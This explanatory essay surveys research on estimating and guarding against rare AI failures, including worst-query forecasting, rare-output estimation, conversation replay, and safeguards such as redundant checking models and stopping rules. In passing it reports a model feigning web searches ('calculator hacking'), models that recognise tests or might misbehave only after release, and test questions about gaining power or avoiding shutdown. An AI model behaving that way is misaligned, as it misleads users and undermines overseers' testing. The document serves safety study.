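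Across the worst-query settings, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50. Since 72 per cent of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these larger errors probably involved very small probabilities, because the average absolute difference was less than 2 percentage points. A developer could use such a forecast to decide which subjects need more testing, but shouldn't rely on it alone to declare a model safe.

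The researchers also measured something easier to calculate than real harm. In most of the experiments, they used the probability of one fixed sentence containing a relevant fact, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. A model can reveal the same fact in many other sentences, and the fact alone may be of little use to an attacker. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The forecast correctly predicted 75 per cent of the cases in which every query in the test set had an elicitation probability below 50 per cent but at least one later query exceeded 50 per cent.

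Jones and colleagues applied the same method to multiple-choice questions in which a model could, for example, choose to gain power or avoid being shut down. They varied the instructions that told the model what kind of assistant to be. On single questions, the straight-line fit had an average error of 5 percentage points, against 12 for the log-normal fit. When they combined the answers to ten questions, the two methods performed about equally well.

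The largest deployments in these experiments had 500,000 queries, while real ones may have billions. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting at that scale requires only a little more extrapolation, because each further factor of ten adds the same distance along the line. But all the measured scores come from the near end of the line, and if it bends slightly beyond them, the error would grow with each factor of ten.

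### When the line bends

Later tests found such errors at much smaller scales. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse examples, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

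They trace the forecast's error to two assumptions. The first is that the scores continue along the line, which requires an exponential tail. A heavier tail makes the forecast too low, and a lighter one makes it too high. The second is that the test set includes the kinds of query that will be most dangerous after release. If one kind makes up 1 in 100,000 queries, a test of 1,000 has a 99 per cent chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million will contain about ten. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from other kinds of query, and the line through them may end far below the real maximum, even if the test is a random sample of later use.

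The forecast would have some error even if the tail were perfectly exponential, because the line depends on only ten noisy scores. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this noise makes the forecast too high on average, which may explain why Jones and colleagues seldom underestimated the risk. On the toxic prompts, the other errors were evidently larger and made the forecast too low.

As a remedy, they repeatedly split a large set of training inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment results from the test set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. They allowed a change to an individual score only if it made that score safer, because otherwise the model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

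In one experiment, a language model was instructed never to reveal a password. Training it for predictability reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60, while training it only to be safer reduced the error by a factor of less than 6. Both lowered the worst-case risk by about the same amount. In a simulated maze with rare traps, training for predictability reduced the forecast error by a factor of 14, which was no better than training the agent directly to score well. Predictability can therefore be a useful goal alongside safety, but only for dangers that appear in the training inputs, because a kind of query absent from those inputs cannot contribute to the error that the training reduces.

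### Estimating one rare output

A developer may want to know the overall probability of a failure instead of the risk of the worst query. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low probability estimation. They used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, which always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). They estimated how often a random input would lead to a particular token, for tokens whose true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

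Wu and Hilton knew the right answers because they had run each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce the target token.

They compared importance sampling with a method that does not need to find any input that makes the model produce the target token. Just before a model chooses a token, its internal state is a list of numbers. The method splits each list into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then combines the first part of every list with the remainder of every other. This turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimated probability is the share of synthetic runs that would produce the token, which assumes that the two parts vary independently.

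Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton nevertheless want to develop methods that don't search for examples, because some failures may be too well hidden to find. They compare finding such failures to reversing a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a string that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string, but anyone can estimate the string's probability by treating all strings as equally likely. A follow-up paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), describes estimates that need no samples and outperform random sampling, but so far only for simple, untrained networks with random weights.

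Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and tokens and found a problem with the original comparison. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and estimated the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined at zero, so Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A developer estimating an unknown risk cannot make that adjustment.

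Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. At each stage, it keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the target token, makes altered copies of them and raises the threshold. If one state in ten passes each of nine stages, the event has a probability of one in a billion, but the tester only has to estimate a probability of one in ten at each stage. The method assumes a particular distribution of internal states, and the estimate may be far too low when the real states do not fit that distribution.

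When overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad, Parulekar and Liu's method matched or beat the others. When underestimates were much worse, Wu and Hilton's synthetic runs did better because their estimates were usually too high. A company screening for a catastrophe may reasonably prefer the less accurate method if it can tolerate the false alarms.

### From single words to harmful answers

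A single token is easy to filter out, but real failures may involve a whole answer or a long series of actions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a model will give a harmful answer to a particular query. Its method is a practical replacement for the fixed sentences used in most of Jones and colleagues' experiments.

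They first sent each of 313 harmful requests to each of five models 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6 per cent of its answers were harmful. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it had answered 74 per cent of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. If each request is tried 10,000 times, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm for 63 per cent of requests. False alarms cannot explain all the results here if the judge is equally reliable for all models, because they could then account for at most 17.9 per cent of requests, the share it flagged for Olmo. But nobody can measure a one-in-a-million failure with a judge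 that is wrong once in 10,000 answers, unless people check what it flags.

To avoid sampling 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then used importance sampling to work out how likely the original model was to give the same answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

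Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For a request about spreading prejudice, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million. Another model then wrote 25 rewordings that were not designed to get round safeguards, and the estimate for the most dangerous of them was 19 per cent. The maximum of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be somewhat too high, but not by enough to explain this gap. A test that includes only one wording of each request may therefore miss almost all of the risk.

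Angell and colleagues also used estimates from 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70 per cent, and their predictions were accurate. However, they divided the requests at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both groups, and the second group was only about twice as large as the first. Predicting under these conditions is much easier than forecasting from a few thousand test queries to billions of real ones.

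Several other groups are trying to make sampling more efficient. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that regularly shifts sampling effort to unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and chemistry. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that needs no access to a model's internal workings but requires a specified probability distribution over prompts. The result is a probability under that distribution, which may differ from the rate among real users.

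### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has a more direct way to make its tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had a new model answer instead. The share of bad answers forecasts the rate after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models, and for GPT-5.4 the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the real rates.

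When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. In the categories where the two could be compared, it was right 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

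The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real product's tools and software closely enough. Without that problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

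Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that this approach can reveal a behaviour nobody had listed. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their automatic audit of replayed conversations would have detected it before that model's release. However, they ran the audit after the release, and calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour.

Replaying conversations also makes it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested, so it is less likely to behave well only because it has recognized a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the traditional tests, 5.4 per cent of real conversations, and a similar share of replayed ones.

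Replaying conversations, like any random sampling, is likely to miss very rare failures. A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, a form of importance sampling.

### Rarity from scale and rarity from novelty

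Tests may miss a failure because it occurs in such a small share of ordinary use that finding it would take many more trials than the testers ran. More trials, a directed search or a good extrapolation can help in this case. Tests may also miss a failure because the situation that causes it did not exist yet or was missing from the testers' data. Drawing more samples from the same data will not reveal that kind of failure.

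Jones and colleagues deal only with scale. Their method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study distribution shift. They hope that past queries will often be representative of future ones, and OpenAI's results give this some support. Between successive GPT-5 models, changes in what users asked caused much smaller errors than the imperfect simulation did. Forecasts for the GPT-5 models based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were wrong by a factor of only 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

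That evidence comes from misbehaviour that happens often enough in ordinary conversations to be counted. The study also left out file attachments, business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent (apart from a separate test on the company's own staff), so its evidence is weakest for the uses where a model can do the most on its own.

A correct estimate of a model's failure rate can become far too low if even a small share of its use changes. Suppose a developer correctly calculates that a model fails once in 10 million uses. After release, people start using it for a new purpose, and the model fails once in every 1,000 uses of this kind. Even if the new purpose makes up only 0.1 per cent of all uses, it adds one failure per million uses overall, so the total rate is 11 times the estimate.

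Attackers can cause such a change deliberately. An input that ordinary users would type once in a billion queries becomes common once someone posts it online and thousands of people copy it. Developers then can't use its old probability to estimate how often the model will receive it.

If testers know how use will change, they can adjust their estimate. In the ice example, the car failed in 20 per cent of icy scenes. A company moving its cars to a colder city, where 1 in 100 scenes has ice, can multiply the two figures and expect a failure in 1 of 500 scenes without running a new test. Failure rates for each condition are therefore more useful than a single overall rate. But the adjustment works only for conditions the testers included, and only if ice in the new city is much like the ice in their tests.

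Wu and Hilton suggest a bolder solution for a model that might look for signs of being in training and misbehave only after release. Testers could define a range of inputs wide enough to give every possible situation after release at least some tiny probability, and then estimate whether the model would ever cause a catastrophe. They wouldn't have to list the dangerous situations, but they would have to define the range, and define "catastrophe" so strictly that no model could trigger it by accident. Existing methods are far from able to do this, since Wu and Hilton's successful experiments involved single tokens and models with at most four layers.

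Williams and colleagues warn that forecasts based on past use, even with a corrected sample, may miss dangers that come with a model's new abilities, because old conversations may not prompt the model to use them. If a new assistant can make payments and its predecessor could not, the old conversations will contain few requests to pay anyone, so replaying all of them would reveal little about how the new assistant handles money.

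## What protects against failures that no test foresees?

A spending limit can protect against failures that nobody has foreseen. An AI agent that can spend at most 1,000 dollars a day cannot spend a million in a day, even if a bug, an attacker or something no one has thought of causes it to try. Other protections try to do more, but they depend on more assumptions. Training for the worst case requires someone to choose which cases are possible. An alarm for unfamiliar situations has to recognize them, and a backup must still work when the main system has failed.

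### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training makes a model's average loss on its training data as small as possible. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) considers a whole collection of possible distributions and minimizes the average loss under the worst of them. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write the problem in essentially this form:

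$$\min_{x}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)]$$

Here x is the decision (for a model, the values of its adjustable numbers), Z is the uncertain situation and ℓ is the loss. The ambiguity set, 𝒫, is a collection of distributions, often all those within a chosen distance of the data's distribution. If that distance is zero, 𝒫 contains only the data's distribution, and DRO becomes ordinary training.

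Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst losses. If q is the fraction of losses to include, then

$$\text{CVaR}_q(L) = \min_{t}\left\{t + \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-t,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

At the minimum, t is the smallest loss in the worst fraction, and the second term is the average amount by which losses in that fraction exceed t.

Suppose a company has to choose between two versions of the software for its delivery robots.

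| | Share of days | Loss, version A | Loss, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 1 | 2 |
| Rain | 9% | 5 | 4 |
| Flood | 1% | 100 | 30 |
| **Average loss** | | **2.35** | **2.46** |
| **CVaR, worst 5% of days** | | **24** | **9.2** |

The worst 5 per cent of days are the 1 per cent with floods and another 4 per cent with rain, so the CVaR of version A is (1 × 100 + 4 × 5)/5 = 24. Version B is slightly worse on average but much better on the worst days.

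CVaR is a kind of DRO. It equals the highest average loss possible when the probabilities can change but none can grow by more than a factor of 1/q. With q at 5 per cent, floods can become 20 times as common. If it floods on 20 per cent of days and rains on the rest, version A loses an average of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5, which is again 24. But CVaR can give more weight only to rare events that appear in the data. If the company's records contain no earthquake, the recorded probability of one is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by 20.

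Other ambiguity sets can include losses larger than any on record. One kind is based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) gives the example of a distance budget of 0.1, which is enough to move the whole distribution by 0.1 or only its worst 0.1 per cent by 100. The second option raises CVaR the most. It increases the average of the worst 0.1 per cent from 42 to 142 for a heavy-tailed loss with a tail index of 3, and from about 4 to about 104 for a thin-tailed one.

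A company that used the last figure would prepare for losses 26 times as large as its data suggest, and it could not tell from the data alone whether 0.1 was the right budget. The tail also shrinks at the same rate in the worst case as in the original, so the method would not correct a mistaken belief that the tail is thin. Lee and colleagues point out that making the set wide enough for black swans may lead to impractical decisions, such as avoiding all risky activities.

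Learning from the shifts already in the data can give more protection for a given loss of accuracy. Londschien (2026) points out in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* that plain CVaR would give extra weight to a hospital whose unreliable thermometers cause high prediction errors, even if its patients are typical. This would not make the model more robust. Londschien therefore separates the model's average error in each environment, which reveals a shift, from the scatter around that average, and applies CVaR only to the average error.

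In Londschien's example, 90 per cent of the training data come from environments shifted by 1 unit in one direction, and 10 per cent from environments shifted by 3 units in another. An older method, anchor regression, needs a penalty weight of 10 to protect against the rare shift. That weight also protects against shifts of 3 units in every other direction, which makes the model less accurate in common environments. The new method protects against the rare shift with a weight of 1 because it covers a diamond-shaped set of shifts, with the training shifts and their opposites at its corners. A shift of 3 units in the first direction lies outside the diamond. The method is efficient because it assumes that future shifts will be like past ones.

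Heavy tails add a further difficulty, since CVaR depends on the observations that are scarcest. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prove that with n observations the error shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$n^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$$

where λ is at most 1 and is lower for heavier tails. No method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions. If λ is 1, four times as much data halves the error. If λ is 0.15, which corresponds to a tail index just above 1.15, it takes about 200 times as much. They also show that a single observation can change which decision looks best, even when one option is clearly better in reality. Their remedy for corrupted data limits the influence of extreme observations, but a record of a real disaster may look much like a corrupted one.

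### Noticing that something is unfamiliar

An anomaly detector only has to recognize that a situation is new, so that a person can take over or the system can stop. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual detectors don't test for this. Some measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and others measure the model's uncertainty about the input's label. Both can miss a new kind of object, because its features can be familiar and the model can give it a wrong label with high confidence.

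In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector rated a random dog as more unusual than a random familiar picture 53.7% of the time, when guessing would have achieved 50%. The classifier had never needed to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so its features for the two overlapped.

They then gave detectors for several larger models an unfair advantage by selecting the features that best revealed a particular set of new pictures. This selection improved the score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but it made the detectors worse at finding other kinds of novelty. A developer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't make this selection.

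Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can still be useful. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that standard methods were quite good at separating the pictures in a widely used training set from several kinds of unfamiliar pictures, but much worse at telling those kinds apart. Operators also need to know which kind an input is, because most unusual inputs are harmless. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues called for detectors that help people decide whether an anomaly is a nuisance or a hazard.

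Computer security offers a more practical test, since attackers invent new methods. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) trained programs to spot attacks in network traffic, left one family of attacks out of the training data, and then tested whether the programs could detect it. They were allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless traffic. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, caught 76.2 per cent of the unfamiliar attacks on average, and another tree-based method, XGBoost, caught 40.2 per cent. Adding a rule that flagged uncertain cases lowered the random forest's figure to 67.0 per cent and raised XGBoost's to 52.7 per cent. Dedicated anomaly detectors did worse on average.

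The averages hide how much the results depended on chance. The researchers trained each program five times, changing only the random seed. One neural network caught 88.2 per cent of unfamiliar botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four. The random forest caught more than 80 per cent of an unfamiliar kind of network scan in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. A company that trains its detector once won't know whether it can catch an unfamiliar attack until one arrives. The only attack family that every program detected was one that floods a server with traffic, probably because the training data still included a similar attack.

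Even a 1 per cent false alarm rate can be too high. If 1 connection in 100,000 is a new kind of attack and a detector catches three-quarters of them, a million connections will produce about 10,000 false alarms and seven or eight correct ones. Hendrycks and colleagues warned of alarm fatigue, in which people who see too many false alarms stop taking alarms seriously.

Training on known anomalies may not help with new ones. *IMPACT* (2026), a method for finding anomalies in data recorded over time, scored 0.996 on familiar anomalies in one dataset and 0.755 on unfamiliar ones. A rival method's score fell from 0.971 to 0.607. Two other methods scored 0.537 and 0.519 on the familiar anomalies, barely better than guessing, but 0.745 and 0.722 on the unfamiliar ones, close to *IMPACT*'s score.

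More general models may do better. *AnomSeer* (2026) trained a multimodal language model to find anomalies in artificial data. The model then did well on segments with an unusual shape, a category missing from that training. But the underlying model had already learned from a large body of general data, so it is hard to know how new the test was, as with the image models tested on LAION-C.

After a system correctly raises an alarm, it also needs a safe way to respond. A robotaxi that stops and asks for help is usually safe, but in the San Francisco blackout the requests came faster than the available staff could answer them. Designers who rely on handing control to a person have to plan for every copy of the system doing so at once.

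### Backups that fail separately

Redundancy works even if nobody knows why a component failed. *Safety Cases* gives the example of a brake cable that snaps too rarely to show up in testing but will snap in some of the many cars sold. Designers can give each wheel an independent brake, so the driver can still stop unless all of them fail together. Similarly, a developer can have several AI systems check one another, so that a single bad decision is not enough to cause a disaster.

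The benefit depends on the failures being independent. Suppose a dangerous action gets through only if three models all make a mistake, and each does so once in 1,000 cases. If their mistakes are independent, all three will fail once in a billion cases. If 1 per cent of each model's mistakes have a cause that makes all three fail, they will fail together about once in 100,000 cases, which is 10,000 times as often. If the three are identical copies that always make the same mistakes, they will fail together once in 1,000 cases, as often as one model would alone.

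Copies of one model have the same blind spots. Running them with some randomness may produce different answers, but an input that confuses one copy will probably confuse the others. Different models trained on similar data can also make the same mistakes. *Safety Cases* recommends training the checking models on different data and says developers can easily measure whether this makes the models' mistakes less correlated.

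However, they can measure it only on the inputs they have. Three models may make different mistakes on ordinary requests and still all fail on a request unlike anything in their training. A black swan could therefore cause all the backups to fail together. *Safety Cases* gives an example of this problem in which AI systems propose long, inscrutable protein sequences for a laboratory to make. The task might be too hard for the models that check the work, and it might also cause the model doing the work to behave unexpectedly.

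For this reason, the argument in *Safety Cases* applies only if real use is not extremely different from testing. Developers must then list why several systems might fail together, such as similar training data, a jailbreak that works on all of them, or a secretly planted trigger phrase. The paper describes its list as illustrative and probably incomplete. With redundancy, developers therefore list shared causes of failure instead of every possible event. This list is much shorter, since the designers of the brakes don't have to imagine everything that could break a single cable, but it still depends on foresight.

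### Limits on exposure

Taleb prefers limiting the possible loss to forecasting it. A limit also makes the expected loss easier to estimate. If an agent fails on at most one day in 10,000 and can't lose more than 1,000 dollars in a day, its expected loss is at most 10 cents a day, however heavy the tail would be without the limit. The developer needs only a bound on the failure rate, and can get one from the rule of three if that rate stays the same.

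The limit has to cover each kind of harm that matters, because an agent with a spending limit may still delete a company's files or publish its customers' addresses. A limit on each agent also doesn't limit the total harm. If 10,000 agents share a fault, and each can spend 1,000 dollars a day, together they can lose 10 million dollars in a day. The developer therefore needs a second limit for all the agents together, enforced in a way that still works when the agents fail.

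Developers can also deploy a system in stages, as *Safety Cases* recommends, changing the conditions of use in small steps. For instance, if a model becomes less reliable the longer it runs, they can extend the running time gradually and watch the error rate. This works well for isolated failures, because they tend to become more common before they start to coincide, but failures that strike many systems at once may come without such a warning.

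A rule for stopping early can limit the number of chances a system has to do harm. *Safety Cases* considers a developer that withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one of them making a serious attempt to cause a catastrophe. If each attempt has a probability s of succeeding and a probability c of being caught, the chance that one succeeds before any is caught is

$$\frac{s}{s+c}$$

Suppose s is 0.1 per cent and c is 10 per cent. A thousand attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success if the developer never reacted. With the stopping rule, the chance is about 1 per cent, however many attempts the systems would otherwise have made.

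The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but a system might learn from the ones that nobody noticed. People also have to recognize a near miss and be willing to act on it. Managers launched Challenger despite the warning from data on damaged O-rings.

### Systems that improve under stress

Taleb uses "antifragile" for things that get stronger under stress, as opposed to robust things, which merely withstand it. Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, applies the idea to machine learning systems that make a series of decisions while the world changes. Such a system's regret is

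$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell_t(a_t) - \ell_t(u_t)\big]$$

where the first term in the brackets is the loss from the system's own action at step t and the second is the loss from a comparison action, such as the best one at that moment. In Jin's definition, a system is antifragile if its regret is a strictly concave function of how much the world changes. Twice as much change must cause less than twice as much regret.

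If regret equals the square root of the amount of change, for example, 100 units of change produce a regret of 10 and 10,000 units produce a regret of 100. Regret per unit falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but the total still rises. Total regret rises in any system that fits the definition, because a strictly concave function that is never negative must keep rising as the amount of change grows without limit. This kind of antifragility is weaker than Taleb's, because the system only gets better at coping with change and does not benefit from it.

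Even this may be impossible. Suppose a coin toss decides at every change which of two actions is right, and the system must act before it sees the result. It will be wrong about half the time, no matter how long it has been learning, so its mistakes will grow roughly in proportion to the number of changes. Jin discusses mathematical results of this kind and replies that real changes often follow patterns that a system can learn. But Jin concedes that assuming smooth or predictable change may rule out surprises from the start.

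Jin and Lee define antifragility in terms of the robustness gap, the loss caused by a distorted picture of the world. The gap at time t, Δ(t), is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy that looks best at that time. A system is antifragile if the average gap falls as people revise their picture, and fragile if it rises. In the earlier example, an agent lost 65 because it chose a policy that looked worth 100 but was really worth 20. If people discover the true value, the agent will choose the other policy and the gap will disappear.

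The lower bound on the gap, Δ(t) ≥ c − (δ + ε), fits this account. Since c is at most the error in the perceived value of the chosen policy, correcting that error also lowers the bound. The bound guarantees a loss only while c exceeds δ + ε.

The gap is hard to measure because nobody knows the true value of every policy. Jin and Lee suggest comparing a system instead with the best model of the world that people can build. That model leaves out any event that nobody has thought of, so the measured gap could shrink to zero while the real one remained large. Jin and Lee say that designing methods to reliably shrink the gap is an open problem, because catastrophes provide little feedback and attackers may adapt faster than defenders.

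### Are black swans inevitable?

Jin and Lee's case for continual stress-testing rests partly on their claim that black swans are inevitable in complex systems. Their theorem states only that a disastrous misperception is possible in any environment with at least three states and two steps. Even this doesn't hold when every action leads to the same reward, because all policies are then equally good and no distortion can cause a loss. The original result by Lee and colleagues shows only that in some environment with three states and two steps, the policy that looks best differs from the one that is best. It doesn't establish how much worse the chosen policy must be, or how common such environments are.

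Jin and Lee offer two further arguments. The first is that AI researchers disagree about extreme risks, so at least one group must be wrong. Jin and Lee think this implies a permanent gap. But a mistaken belief causes a loss only if the people who hold it make the decisions and would have decided differently without it. Decision-makers who are too pessimistic may miss out on benefits without causing a disaster.

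The second argument is stronger. Security researchers have repeatedly found new ways to attack machine learning systems, including tiny changes to pictures, altered physical objects and hidden triggers planted during training. According to Jin and Lee, people considered each attack unlikely or impractical until someone demonstrated how easily it worked. This record is a good reason to expect more surprises, but it doesn't show that one of them must be catastrophic.

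### Is it safe to experiment?

Deliberately stressing a system may cause the harm that the stress is meant to prevent. Jin replies that antifragility should add to ordinary safeguards, not replace them, and that experiments should permit only failures that people can recover from. Hospitals and power companies can use simulations or small trials. Jin adds that natural disturbances may already provide enough to learn from, reducing the need to create more.

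Jin and Lee advise testers to use detailed simulations, isolated wards or separate networks where possible. A test that has to take place in the real world should start with a small group of users or a less critical task, and the users should consent and have a fallback. Jin and Lee also suggest a shared register of AI failures, like the public lists of software vulnerabilities, so that an event that surprised one company would not surprise the others. Whoever discovers a flaw should first tell the developers privately and give them a short time to fix it, to avoid helping attackers.

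These are reasonable answers to the worry about reckless testing, but they don't settle how much developers will learn from the tests. Jin and Lee compare stress to vaccination and exercise, which strengthen the body. But a vaccine mainly protects against one disease or a few related ones, and training on one kind of distortion likewise mostly helps with similar distortions. They also cite evolution, which makes a species hardier partly through the deaths of its weaker members, and a developer may similarly learn a great deal from a disaster without helping its victims.

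Small trials can also miss failures that appear only at scale. A trial with ten robotaxis would not have produced the backlog of requests for help that hundreds of them caused in San Francisco. If a company increases its fleet in steps and simulates a blackout at each step, it may see waiting times for help begin to rise while the fleet is still small enough for people to move the cars by hand.
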